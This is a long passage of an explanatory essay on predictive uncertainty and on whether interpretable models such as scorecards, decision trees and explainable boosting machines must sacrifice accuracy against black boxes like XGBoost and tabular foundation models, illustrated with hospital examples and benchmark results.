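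A patient would most like a guarantee that holds for people with exactly her measurements. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the aim as predictions "valid for a given individual, not merely on average over a population". No method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions. If measurements are continuous, almost certainly nobody in the records matches the patient exactly, so we cannot use the records to rule out that people with her measurements stay for 2 days, or for 200. A method that guaranteed 90 per cent coverage for her in every conceivable population would have to include each possible stay at least 90 per cent of the time. It would do no better than ignoring the data and giving nine patients in ten an unlimited range and the tenth an empty one. *Conformal Prediction Through the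 Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument.

Like the proof about SHAP and deep trees, this one relies on functions that can do anything between the observed cases. Real illnesses are rarely so erratic. A doctor who assumes that risk changes smoothly with age and blood oxygen can learn something about this patient from similar ones, but her conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption. She can also measure how far a method falls short of the individual guarantee, which *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats as essential.

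### Doubt about the model itself

A predicted 50 per cent risk of deterioration can mean that the hospital has seen thousands of similar patients, half of whom deteriorated, or that the model's training data included no similar patients. Calibration and coverage do not distinguish between these cases.

Modellers can try to quantify a model's uncertainty with an ensemble. They train the same kind of model several times, from different random starting values or on different samples of the records, and compare the predictions. Suppose five models estimate one patient's risk at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 per cent, and another's at 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent. The average is 50 per cent for both, but the second patient's estimate clearly depends far more on the starting values or records used in training.

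Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the model's parameters and use the data to update it. Parameter values that fit the data well become more probable, and the final prediction averages the predictions from all values, weighted by their updated probabilities. If many values remain plausible but give different predictions for a patient, the model's prediction for that patient is uncertain. The exact calculation is rarely feasible for large models, so practitioners approximate it.

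Simeone also describes credal sets, which are sets of probabilities that the data have not ruled out. If 30 of 100 matching patients deteriorated, his formula gives a 95 per cent guarantee that the true rate is within 15 points of 30 per cent. If 3,000 of 10,000 deteriorated, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points. A cautious decision maker can choose the action whose worst case within that range is the least bad.

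### Chance and ignorance

Researchers commonly divide predictive uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The most popular way to calculate them uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + the rest

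The first term on the right is supposed to be the aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest of the total is supposed to be epistemic. Both patients above have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the patient on whom the five models agree, nearly all of it counts as aleatoric. For the other, 0.6 bits count as aleatoric and 0.4 as epistemic. On the usual interpretation, more training data would remove the 0.4 bits of epistemic uncertainty and leave the other 0.6.

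*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that this reading treats several different quantities as one. "Aleatoric" can refer to the randomness in how the training data arose, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, or the average entropy of the current members' predictions. These coincide only in special cases. For example, a model of the wrong form might stay unsure about an outcome that involves no chance, however much data it sees. The 0.6 bits are only an estimate, from five models trained on limited data, of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that such estimates could be far off when data were scarce, even in very simple problems where they could calculate everything exactly.

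Their alternative starts from the decision. Uncertainty is the loss one expects from the best available action, given one's current beliefs. With squared error as the loss, this turns out to be the variance, and with logarithmic loss it is entropy, so the familiar measures are special cases. The hospital's losses were 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, which gives

uncertainty = the smaller of 4p and 1 − p

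The hospital's expected loss is highest at the decision threshold, p = 0.2, where it equals 0.8. At p = 0.5, a patient's outcome is hardest to predict, but the hospital knows what to do with her, and its expected loss is only 0.5.

The reducible part of uncertainty is how much this expected loss would fall with more data. It depends on the loss, how the model learns and how the new data are gathered, so it isn't a fixed property of the patient or the model. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount of data. They also warn that a model's own uncertainty is no substitute for testing the model against real outcomes.

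### When more data does not help

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns part of this complaint into a theorem. His example uses coin tosses, but here it is adapted to a hospital. Suppose all the records are for adults, and whether an adult deteriorates is pure chance, like a coin toss. Among children, either all deteriorate or none do, and at the outset both possibilities are equally likely. The model has to make a prediction for a child.

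The uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is epistemic, because someone who knew the rule for children would have no uncertainty. A million more adult records would not reduce it, since they contain no information about children, but the outcome of a single child would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be both what the entropy formula measures and what more training data removes, although researchers routinely define it both ways. Young proposes three categories instead of two: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only different data would remove.

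One objection is that "reducible" was always meant loosely, as reducible by some data or other. Young replies that people build systems on the strict meaning. Some of these systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases from the usual source, which would achieve nothing in his example. That case is extreme, but even if one record in 10,000 concerned a child, the hospital would need thousands of records before its uncertainty fell much.

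The asthma pattern in the pneumonia project is a real example of much the same problem. More records of asthmatic patients in intensive care could not have shown what would have happened to those patients at home.

Ensembles don't reliably detect this kind of ignorance. Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on a version of his problem with some exceptions to the rule. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368, on a scale where a fair coin's uncertainty is 0.693, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The networks came to agree because, as they improved, they all converged on 50 per cent, which is the best prediction for someone who doesn't know the rule.

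That result concerns models that learn across many versions of a problem. The usual ensemble, trained repeatedly on one dataset, can fail in the opposite direction. For linear models with more parameters than cases, Young proves that the variance between members is proportional to the square of the spread of their random starting values. Doubling that spread quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even though the data haven't changed. Ensembles in practice fall somewhere between these two situations, so the theorems don't show how misleading any particular one is. Young also notes that members drawn faithfully from the Bayesian distribution would have disagreed by the right amount, so the problem is how people train ensembles, not the use of disagreement as a measure.

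### What the division is still good for

Despite both critiques, decision-makers still have to choose whether to act now or find out more first, which is the practical question behind the division. A rough answer can be enough. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that the disagreement term, though a flawed estimate, was better than total entropy for choosing which new cases to label for training. They suggest that it tracks how much a model would learn about its parameters from the next few cases, even though it is a poor estimate of the effect of unlimited data.

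For a hospital, Young's categories call for different ways of getting data. If the records contain too few similar patients, the hospital can reasonably wait for more or pool data with another hospital. If the records leave out a kind of patient or treatment, it needs a different source, such as a trial. The model's output may not show which of these applies, so someone has to know how the records were produced.

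A new measurement may also reduce uncertainty that looks like pure chance. A patient with a 20 per cent risk has an expected loss of 0.8. Suppose a blood test would put two thirds of such patients at 5 per cent and one third at 50 per cent. Their expected losses would be 0.2 and 0.5, an average of 0.3, so the test is worth up to 0.5 units. For a patient with a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss is only 0.04, so even a perfect test could not be worth more than that.

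## Must an interpretable model be less accurate? The theoretical argument

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict", a problem he called the Occam dilemma. He had helped to develop CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and had invented the random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and thought doctors had no way to interpret "fifty trees hooked together". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman was wrong about most problems of the kind he studied.

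Many people know the dilemma between accuracy and interpretability from a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used in 2016 to announce a programme on explainable AI. It placed learning methods along a falling curve, from accurate and opaque to interpretable and inaccurate. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubts that comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep neural network from 2018 would produce a fair version. Anyone can produce such a curve by removing parts of a good model until it predicts badly.

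### Two sets of models

One version of Breiman's claim is true by definition. Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot beat the best of all on the training data:

lowest training loss among readable models ≥ lowest training loss among all models

The best interpretable model can be as accurate as the best model of any kind, or so close that the difference doesn't matter. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes two sets of models, those whose loss is within a small margin of the best and those that people can read. Requiring a readable model increases the loss by more than that margin only if no model is in both sets. Suppose the best model of any kind has a loss of 0.100, and a hospital treats anything up to 0.105 as equally good. If one scorecard has a loss of 0.104, the hospital can use it, even if most scorecards do badly.

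The answer therefore depends on which models count as interpretable. Rudin thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and CART trees. A generalized additive model can fit curves that a linear model cannot, such as the risk of re-arrest, which falls with age and then levels off. Breiman based his grade for all decision trees on CART, which chooses one split at a time and so may miss a better tree of the same size.

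Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman in 2001 that an elaborate scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. However, Hoadley's models used around 30 inputs, and few people could follow one in their heads as a doctor can follow a scorecard with three.

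### How a restriction can improve predictions

The inequality concerns training data, and accuracy concerns new cases. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, split a model's error on new cases into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is what gets added because training has only limited data and picks a different model. Restricting the class can never reduce the first part, but it often reduces the second. With invented numbers:

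| Records | Class of models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Error on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | Readable | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | All | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | Readable | 12% | 0.1% | 12.1% |

The readable model is more accurate with 1,000 records but less accurate with a million. These numbers follow the theory, in which the upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of records and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the model class can reproduce every possible pattern of outcomes. More data reduces the estimation error of both classes but does not change their approximation error.

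Using a readable model therefore helps when the dataset is small, but a black box may get much of the same benefit from other ways of preventing overfitting, such as penalising large weights.

### What simplicity costs, step by step

When readability does have a cost, one can try to measure it. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, choose a numerical measure of interpretability and find the lowest loss at each level of it. Their small example predicts a child's age from height and weight, using a linear model and counting its coefficients:

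| Coefficients | Lowest mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.04 |
| One (height) | 0.42 |
| Two (height and weight) | 0.25 |

Going from two coefficients to one raises the error by 0.17, which is the price of the simpler model.

How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on how interpretability is measured. The best model with two coefficients predicts a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in rescaled units. If someone reads it one term at a time, starting with weight, the first step is a model in which heavier children are younger. Its error is 4.74, worse than using no inputs at all. Choosing the best one-coefficient model first, then adding a second term without changing the first, gives errors of 0.42 and then 0.39. Requiring a two-coefficient model to make sense at each step, rather than only at the end, therefore raises its error by 0.14.

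These losses in accuracy also apply only within the class of linear models. A curve for height might predict age better than a straight line, and a doctor could still read it.

### The Rashomon argument

Measuring the price requires finding the best readable model, which can be slow. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, look for grounds to expect a good readable model before anyone has found one. They start from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them:

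Rashomon set = every model in the class with loss ≤ lowest loss + θ

The margin θ is the modeller's choice. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls inside the set. Rudin's version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Noisy outcomes enlarge the set of good models.
2. A large set of good models contains whole balls of models. (A ball is a model together with everything within some distance of it.)
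3. Each ball of complex models contains a simpler one, because simple models can approximate complex ones.
4. So some good models are simple.

Breiman used the Rashomon effect, in which different models can fit the same data equally well, to argue against statisticians who believed that their model showed how nature works. Rudin uses it to argue against Breiman's other claim, that there is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. She concludes that when the Rashomon effect is large, there is generally no such trade-off.

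### Does noise create good models?

Suppose one model is wrong about 10 per cent of patients and a simpler one about 14 per cent. If 20 per cent of the outcomes are then reversed at random, the first model's error becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 per cent, and the second's becomes 28.4 per cent. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so with a margin of 3 points the simpler model is now in the Rashomon set.

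Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove that randomly reversing labels raises the variance of a model's loss. In the example above, the first model's variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance tends to widen the gap between training and test results. Modellers who notice the gap tend to switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of models tend to perform nearly as well as the best one. As the researchers reversed more labels in four real datasets, the tree depth that did best in validation fell. In another test, on 12 datasets with up to 25 per cent of labels reversed, the number of good trees increased on average.

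This evidence supports the first premise, although Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link rests mostly on experiments rather than tight bounds. The last step of their path supports the conclusion less than it may seem to. The Rashomon ratio compares each model with the best in its own class, so a class containing only the rule "send everyone home" has a ratio of 100 per cent, however inaccurate that rule is. A high ratio in a simple class means that models that are good by that class's standards are easy to find. Whether they match a black box depends on the earlier step, in which the simpler class did better in validation. That class is also only simpler than the one used before it. In the same experiments, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, which adds up many small trees, but a model with fewer trees can still be far too big to read.

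### Is there a simple model in every ball?

The second premise is easy to accept if the loss is smooth, meaning that small changes in predictions change the loss only slightly. With squared loss, a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible by exactly the average squared distance between its predictions and the true probabilities. If θ is 0.01, any model that is at most 10 percentage points off for every patient is in the set, because 0.1² = 0.01. These models form a ball around the true probabilities, whether or not the outcomes are noisy.

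So the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Semenova, Rudin and Parr require the simple class to "cover" the complex one, meaning that every complex model has a simple one within a chosen distance. Model D, from the discussion of SHAP, shows how this can fail. Fast breathing cuts the risk from 16 to 6 per cent if oxygen is normal but raises it from 18 to 56 per cent if oxygen is low. Suppose those are the true risks and the four groups are equally common. The best model that adds a fixed amount for each finding is 12 percentage points off for every group. Its excess loss is 0.12² = 0.0144, which exceeds the margin of 0.01. A decision tree with four end points, however, gives all four risks exactly.

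One class of readable models can therefore contain a good model when another does not, so it makes sense to try several. But no readable class can represent every function. A decision tree may need more than a million end points to represent a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs, while a readable tree has perhaps a dozen.

Semenova and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need this kind of cover. Suppose a complex class has 100,000 models, 1 per cent of them good, and the simple class is a random sample from it. A sample of 526 models then gives at least a 99 per cent chance that the best simple model does nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the sample has to contain 5,156. The researchers call the set-up artificial, but suggest that simple models may be spread among complex ones almost as evenly as a random sample would be. That is a large assumption,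 because small trees are all coarse in the same way, and if the good models share a fine pattern, every small tree could miss it.

Noise alone doesn't make the premise true. Imagine that patients can have any combination of ten findings, which makes 1,024 combinations, and that each combination's risk is either 30 or 70 per cent, chosen at random. Outcomes are very noisy, since even a perfect model would be right only 70 per cent of the time. With a million records, a table with one row for each combination would come close to that limit, while a small tree would do barely better than a coin toss. With 1,000 records, the table would be right only about 55 per cent of the time and would lose most of its advantage over the tree.

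That last figure helps explain why the Rashomon argument often seems to work. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, points out that modellers with noisy labels must simplify to avoid overfitting, even when a complex process produced the data. This is true for a fixed amount of data, but noise only raises the number of records needed to learn a complicated pattern. A bank with tens of millions of loans may have enough records where a hospital with a few thousand patients does not.

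Real risks are seldom as erratic as the ones in that table, so the argument makes it reasonable to expect an accurate simple model, but doesn't guarantee one. Nobody can check its main condition directly, because whether a simple model is good depends on cases that haven't happened yet. Semenova and her co-authors suggest that if several standard methods do equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort. This indirect sign is useful, but it can mislead when all the methods are complex. A random forest and a neural network, for example, could do equally well because both found a pattern that no small model can express.

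### Recidivism and chairs

Rudin limits the argument to problems with noisy outcomes. Two defendants with the same age and record can behave differently after release, and one borrower may repay a loan while another with the same accounts doesn't. By contrast, the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". She thinks these two kinds of problem have almost nothing in common in practice, and that machine learning researchers misjudged the trade-off because so many of them worked on images. Neural networks now dominate vision and language but, in her view, haven't "made a dent" in noisy problems.

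The boundary between noisy and noiseless problems is less firm than this suggests, for two reasons. First, noise depends on the inputs as well as the outcome. A hospital might reduce it by adding scans and doctors' notes to its records, but perhaps only a complicated model can use them. Second, language doesn't fit neatly in the noiseless group. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, which is often uncertain, and big networks do this far better than small ones. These networks learn from enormous amounts of text, so their success fits the view that the amount of data matters as much as the noise.

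Rudin argues that image models can be interpretable too, but in a different sense. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's throat, and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the comparisons produce the prediction. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, though, so a reader can see which throat it matched but not why the two count as alike.

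### Who does the work?

Sometimes a readable model could be as accurate as any other, but finding it would take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which a short rule fits the data perfectly, such as "refuse the loan if A and B, or C and D, or E and F". If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such rules in that form. An efficient algorithm can learn an equally accurate model if the model is allowed to be a long list of conditions that must all hold. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 candidate conditions.

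Worst cases like this don't make every search hopeless. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that finds the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible list for arrest records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

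Human labour may be harder to reduce. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, accept that readable models can often match black boxes, but point out that this takes a lot of specialist knowledge. On their account, the trade-off is then between interpretability and expert time. That can matter in their own field, where the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, collects data faster than anyone can analyse it. An image from its 2018 observations appeared only in 2024. Mistakes in this field are unlikely to hurt anyone, and astronomers can check a black box's results against other methods.

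Rudin agrees about the labour but thinks it is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. She adds that the work can improve accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on the same data. The larger gains came after people read the models, noticed errors in the records and rebuilt the inputs, so in this project interpretability improved accuracy. A fairer test would also give the improved inputs to a black box, which might have gained just as much. Even then, the team would have needed a readable model to find the errors.

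For a hospital, the comparison depends on how many patients the model serves. Expert labour is mostly needed to build the model, but an extra error per thousand patients recurs for as long as the model is in use. If a few months of work can remove that error, the work is probably justified for a model that thousands of patients depend on, but may not be for one used in a single small clinic.

### Reading some of the cases

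A hospital that can't find one readable model for everyone can use a hybrid, in which a readable model decides the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a black box. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, build hybrids from decision trees. In their simplest method, CART grows an ordinary tree, and a second step decides which of its end groups to hand over. Suppose a tree sorts 1,000 patients into three groups:

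| Group | Patients | Tree's errors | Black box's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 300 | 30 | 24 |
| 3 | 200 | 60 | 30 |

The tree alone makes 100 errors and the black box alone makes 63. If only group 3 goes to the black box, the total is 70, and the hospital can still read the decisions for 80 per cent of patients. If group 2 goes too, the total falls to 64, but the hospital can read only half of the decisions.

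To choose between these, the hospital adds a penalty λ for each patient whose decision it can't interpret. It assigns a group to the black box when the black box's errors plus the penalties total less than the tree's errors. With λ = 0.05, 20 such patients count as one error. Group 3 goes to the black box, because 30 errors plus 10 in penalties is 40, less than the tree's 60 errors. Group 2 stays with the tree, because the black box's total would be 24 + 15 = 39, more than the tree's 30 errors.

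Schwartz and colleagues found that designing a tree with the black box in mind did little better than converting one afterwards. Across 15 real datasets, their three methods, including a search for the best possible tree, were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on average. Converting an ordinary tree works less well when the black box is much better at some kinds of case than others, because ordinary tree training is not designed to find those differences.

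They also tried a hybrid on photographs of birds. A neural network first identified features that people can name. A decision tree with at most eight questions then used those features to choose the species or passed the photograph to a black box. The hybrid was as accurate as a model that used a neural network with 60,000 parameters for the second stage, and the tree classified 57 per cent of the photographs without the black box. However, the network that identified the features was not interpretable.

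A hybrid model avoids the weakness of local explanations such as SHAP when its prediction comes from the tree. Patients with the same answers to the tree's questions get the same prediction, so a doctor who reads one patient's path knows how the model treats all of them. The remaining patients get a prediction without such a path. They tend to be the hardest to predict with the tree, and a doctor might most want to check the reasoning in their cases.

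## How much accuracy interpretable models give up in practice

An accurate readable model is theoretically possible for many problems but not guaranteed, so any loss of accuracy has to be measured in experiments. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* cites an early experiment by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of far more complex ones on a public collection of datasets. Researchers have since run much larger comparisons. The results depend on which readable models they allow, how strong the black boxes are, and how they express the difference in accuracy.

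### One gap, two readings

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, needed reference points for a test of explanation methods, so they trained several models on the same public datasets. Their black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and gradient boosting, in which each new small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The readable models were a linear model and an additive model that fits a smooth curve to each input. Eight of the datasets had a yes-or-no outcome:

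| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the additive model ranks the negative case higher in 100, and the black boxes do so in 83.

A supporter of readable models would say that the gap is only 0.017. Guessing already scores 0.5, so the additive model improves on guessing by 0.400 and the black boxes by 0.417. On Hand's way of counting, the additive model has about 96 per cent of the black boxes' predictive power. A supporter of black boxes would divide the same 0.017 by what the additive model still lacks:

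0.017 / (1 − 0.900) = 17 per cent

The black boxes make 17 per cent fewer ranking mistakes than the additive model. Both calculations are correct, but people who quote only one of them can seem to disagree about the facts when they don't.

The second figure may be too low, because no model can reach an AUC of 1 if the outcome is partly chance. If the limit for these datasets were 0.940, the black boxes would have gained 0.017 of a possible 0.040, or 43 per cent. The 0.917 is also an average over four kinds of black box, and picking the best one for each dataset would probably give a higher AUC. None of these percentages measures how much the gap would matter to a hospital, which depends on the mistakes made at the hospital's own decision threshold.

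### How readable is readable?

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp limited readable models to at most seven elements (nodes in a tree, rules in a list or coefficients in a linear model), because psychologists often give seven as the number of items people can hold in mind. On 90 datasets with two possible outcomes, they compared the best such model with the best black box. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that get flagged.

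The best black box was the most accurate model on 69 per cent of the datasets. The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, so an average would describe hardly any of them well. Black boxes tended to gain more accuracy where a straight line separated the two outcomes poorly, and less where the data were noisy, which fits the Rashomon argument.

A popular account of this study, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, tells managers that they could have used a readable model on almost 70 per cent of the datasets "without sacrificing accuracy". That seems to reverse the result, since the readable model did at least as well on the other 31 per cent (28 datasets). One could defend the article's advice by treating a very small loss as no loss, but the 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the loss was that small.

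The same researchers also trained the small models on a black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. Where black boxes had been more accurate, this improved the small models' accuracy on average, perhaps because the black box had smoothed out some of the noise. A team that ends up using an interpretable model may therefore still find a black box useful for training it.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, allowed much more complexity in the new generation of generalized additive models they studied. A well-known example, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds each input's curve out of many tiny trees and can add a few terms that combine two inputs. With 40 inputs, such a model would far exceed the limit set by the rule of seven. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*,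 describe the study's findings as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but criticise its small selection of datasets.

These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model small enough to remember is often less accurate than a black box, but the gap is smaller for a model that people have to study on a screen.

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 16 interpretable methods, 216 real datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. They didn't include black boxes, so their results don't measure how much accuracy interpretable methods give up. The choice of interpretable method still mattered. When the outcome was a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently the most accurate. When the outcome was yes or no, no method was reliably ahead, and the properties of a dataset gave no useful hint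 about which would do best. A hospital predicting deterioration should therefore try several interpretable models, because a black box that beats one badly chosen tree may not beat the others.

Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for the smallest adequate model, or that fit complicated shapes, took much longer to train than standard ones. They call this extra time an "interpretability tax". The modeller spends it when building or updating the model, which makes it easier to accept than extra mistakes about patients.

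### A stronger opponent

For years the leading black box for tabular data was gradient boosting, in programs such as XGBoost. In 2025 and 2026 tabular foundation models overtook it. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its makers train in advance, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. A hospital gives it the records of past patients together with a new patient's, and the network returns a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters that accepts tables of up to a million rows. Such a model is hard to interpret in an unusual way, because the hospital never gets a model of its own patients to inspect. Each prediction comes from the general network and all the past records at once.

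Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report on a rival model, give the October 2026 standings on two public benchmarks. TabArena has 51 datasets and 99 entries. BeyondArena has 142 datasets and 41 entries, and some of its tests use later periods or groups that the training data left out, such as a new hospital. In this selection, XGBoost, the EBM and the linear model appear in their strongest versions, which combine several tuned models:

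| | TabArena: Elo | TabArena: error gap | BeyondArena: Elo | BeyondArena: error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,429 | 7.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 1,377 | 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 17.8% | 1,113 | 19.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% | not listed | not listed |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 908 | 29.0% |

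In the Elo rating system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means that a player should win about ten times for every loss. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points on TabArena, so it should do better on about 98 per cent of datasets. But Elo counts only wins, not their size. A model that beat every rival on every dataset would have an enormous rating even if the margins were too small for its users to notice.

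The error gap, which the benchmarks call improvability, is the percentage by which a method's error on a dataset would fall if one switched to the best entry for that dataset. TabArena measures error on yes-or-no outcomes as 1 minus the AUC, so the 17 per cent in the earlier example is the same kind of number.

The gaps are easier to compare if the best entry's error is set to 100. The EBM's gap of 20.6 per cent then corresponds to an error of 100 / (1 − 0.206), or about 126. On this rough scale, XGBoost's error is 122, TabPFN-3.5's is 108, Kumo-Tabular's is 105 and the linear model's is 151. The EBM's error is therefore only 3 or 4 per cent higher than XGBoost's, but about 20 per cent higher than Kumo-Tabular's.

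On average, interpretable models now give up some accuracy on tabular data, because black boxes have improved. EBMs gave up almost none when boosted trees were the best black boxes, but linear models were already less accurate in this comparison. Anyone who says that "interpretable models" do well on tabular data should therefore say which ones.

The EBM also comes closer to XGBoost when predicting categories than when predicting numbers. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, its gap is 22.1 per cent against XGBoost's 20.1. On the 13 datasets where the outcome is a number, its gap is 16.4 per cent against 11.1. Combining several EBMs makes them harder to read, but a single tuned EBM does almost as well as the combination, with an overall gap of 21.2 per cent.

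The error gap exaggerates what a user could gain, because it compares each method with whichever of the 99 entries did best on each dataset. Nobody could have known those winners beforehand, and some won by luck. But this affects every row of the table, so it can't explain why the foundation models are so far ahead of the EBM.

BeyondArena is closer to what a hospital faces when it uses a model on next year's patients, but it lists no EBM. Linear models are still far behind on it, and the order of the black boxes is less settled than on TabArena. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on later periods, unseen groups and large tables, although they lost that advantage on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

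### From averages to one hospital

A 20 per cent difference in error can mean many mistakes or few, depending on how common mistakes are. *TabTune* (2025), which describes a software library for these models, reports that foundation models were typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, which means 20 to 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar lead, with average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification datasets. TabPFN also stayed ahead on average when the researchers distorted the data in eight ways, though in one case the difference could have been due to chance.

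A hospital would need a very good reason to use a model that made 20 avoidable mistakes per 1,000 patients. But the averages cover many kinds of data, and medical records don't always follow them. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3, the version before 3.5, scored slightly higher than XGBoost on diabetes and heart disease. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive care records, with 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other.

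*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an EBM with foundation models at screening for cardiovascular disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430 and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.005 wouldn't matter, and the EBM was never behind any alternative by that much. They attribute the differences in published accuracy to leakage, which happens when an input gives away the answer, such as using whether people take heart medication to predict whether they have heart disease. A careless choice of inputs can therefore matter more than the choice between an interpretable model and a black box.

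The EBM also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. But speed is a weak reason to choose an EBM, because TabPFN-3.5 can, according to Prior Labs, process the past records once, store the results and then score new cases in well under a second.

The survey shows that the average gap on TabArena is a poor guide to a particular problem, though one survey can't show that EBMs match foundation models on medical data in general. A hospital can measure its own gap with little work, because a foundation model needs no training. If an EBM comes close to the foundation model on the hospital's records, the hospital can use the EBM and lose little accuracy. If the foundation model is much more accurate, the EBM has probably missed something in the data, such as a combination of three findings, and the modellers can look for it before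 they give up on a readable model.

### A nurses' form against XGBoost

Benchmarks usually compare new models with one another, but a hospital more often has to decide whether to replace a tool it already uses. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*. Nurses at the Johns Hopkins hospitals in Maryland fill in a form every shift to estimate how likely a patient is to fall. The form has 18 yes-or-no items, each worth a number of points, and the total puts the patient in a low, moderate or high risk category. Experts chose the points without fitting them to data.

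The researchers kept the form and let an algorithm choose new points. They did not allow negative points, and within three of the form's categories a more serious finding could never count for less than a milder one. They then compared the result with XGBoost, using the form's items alone and also with 22 further items from the patients' records:

| AUC | Items on the form | With further items |
|---|---|---|
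| Current form | 0.86 | |
| Form with new points | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

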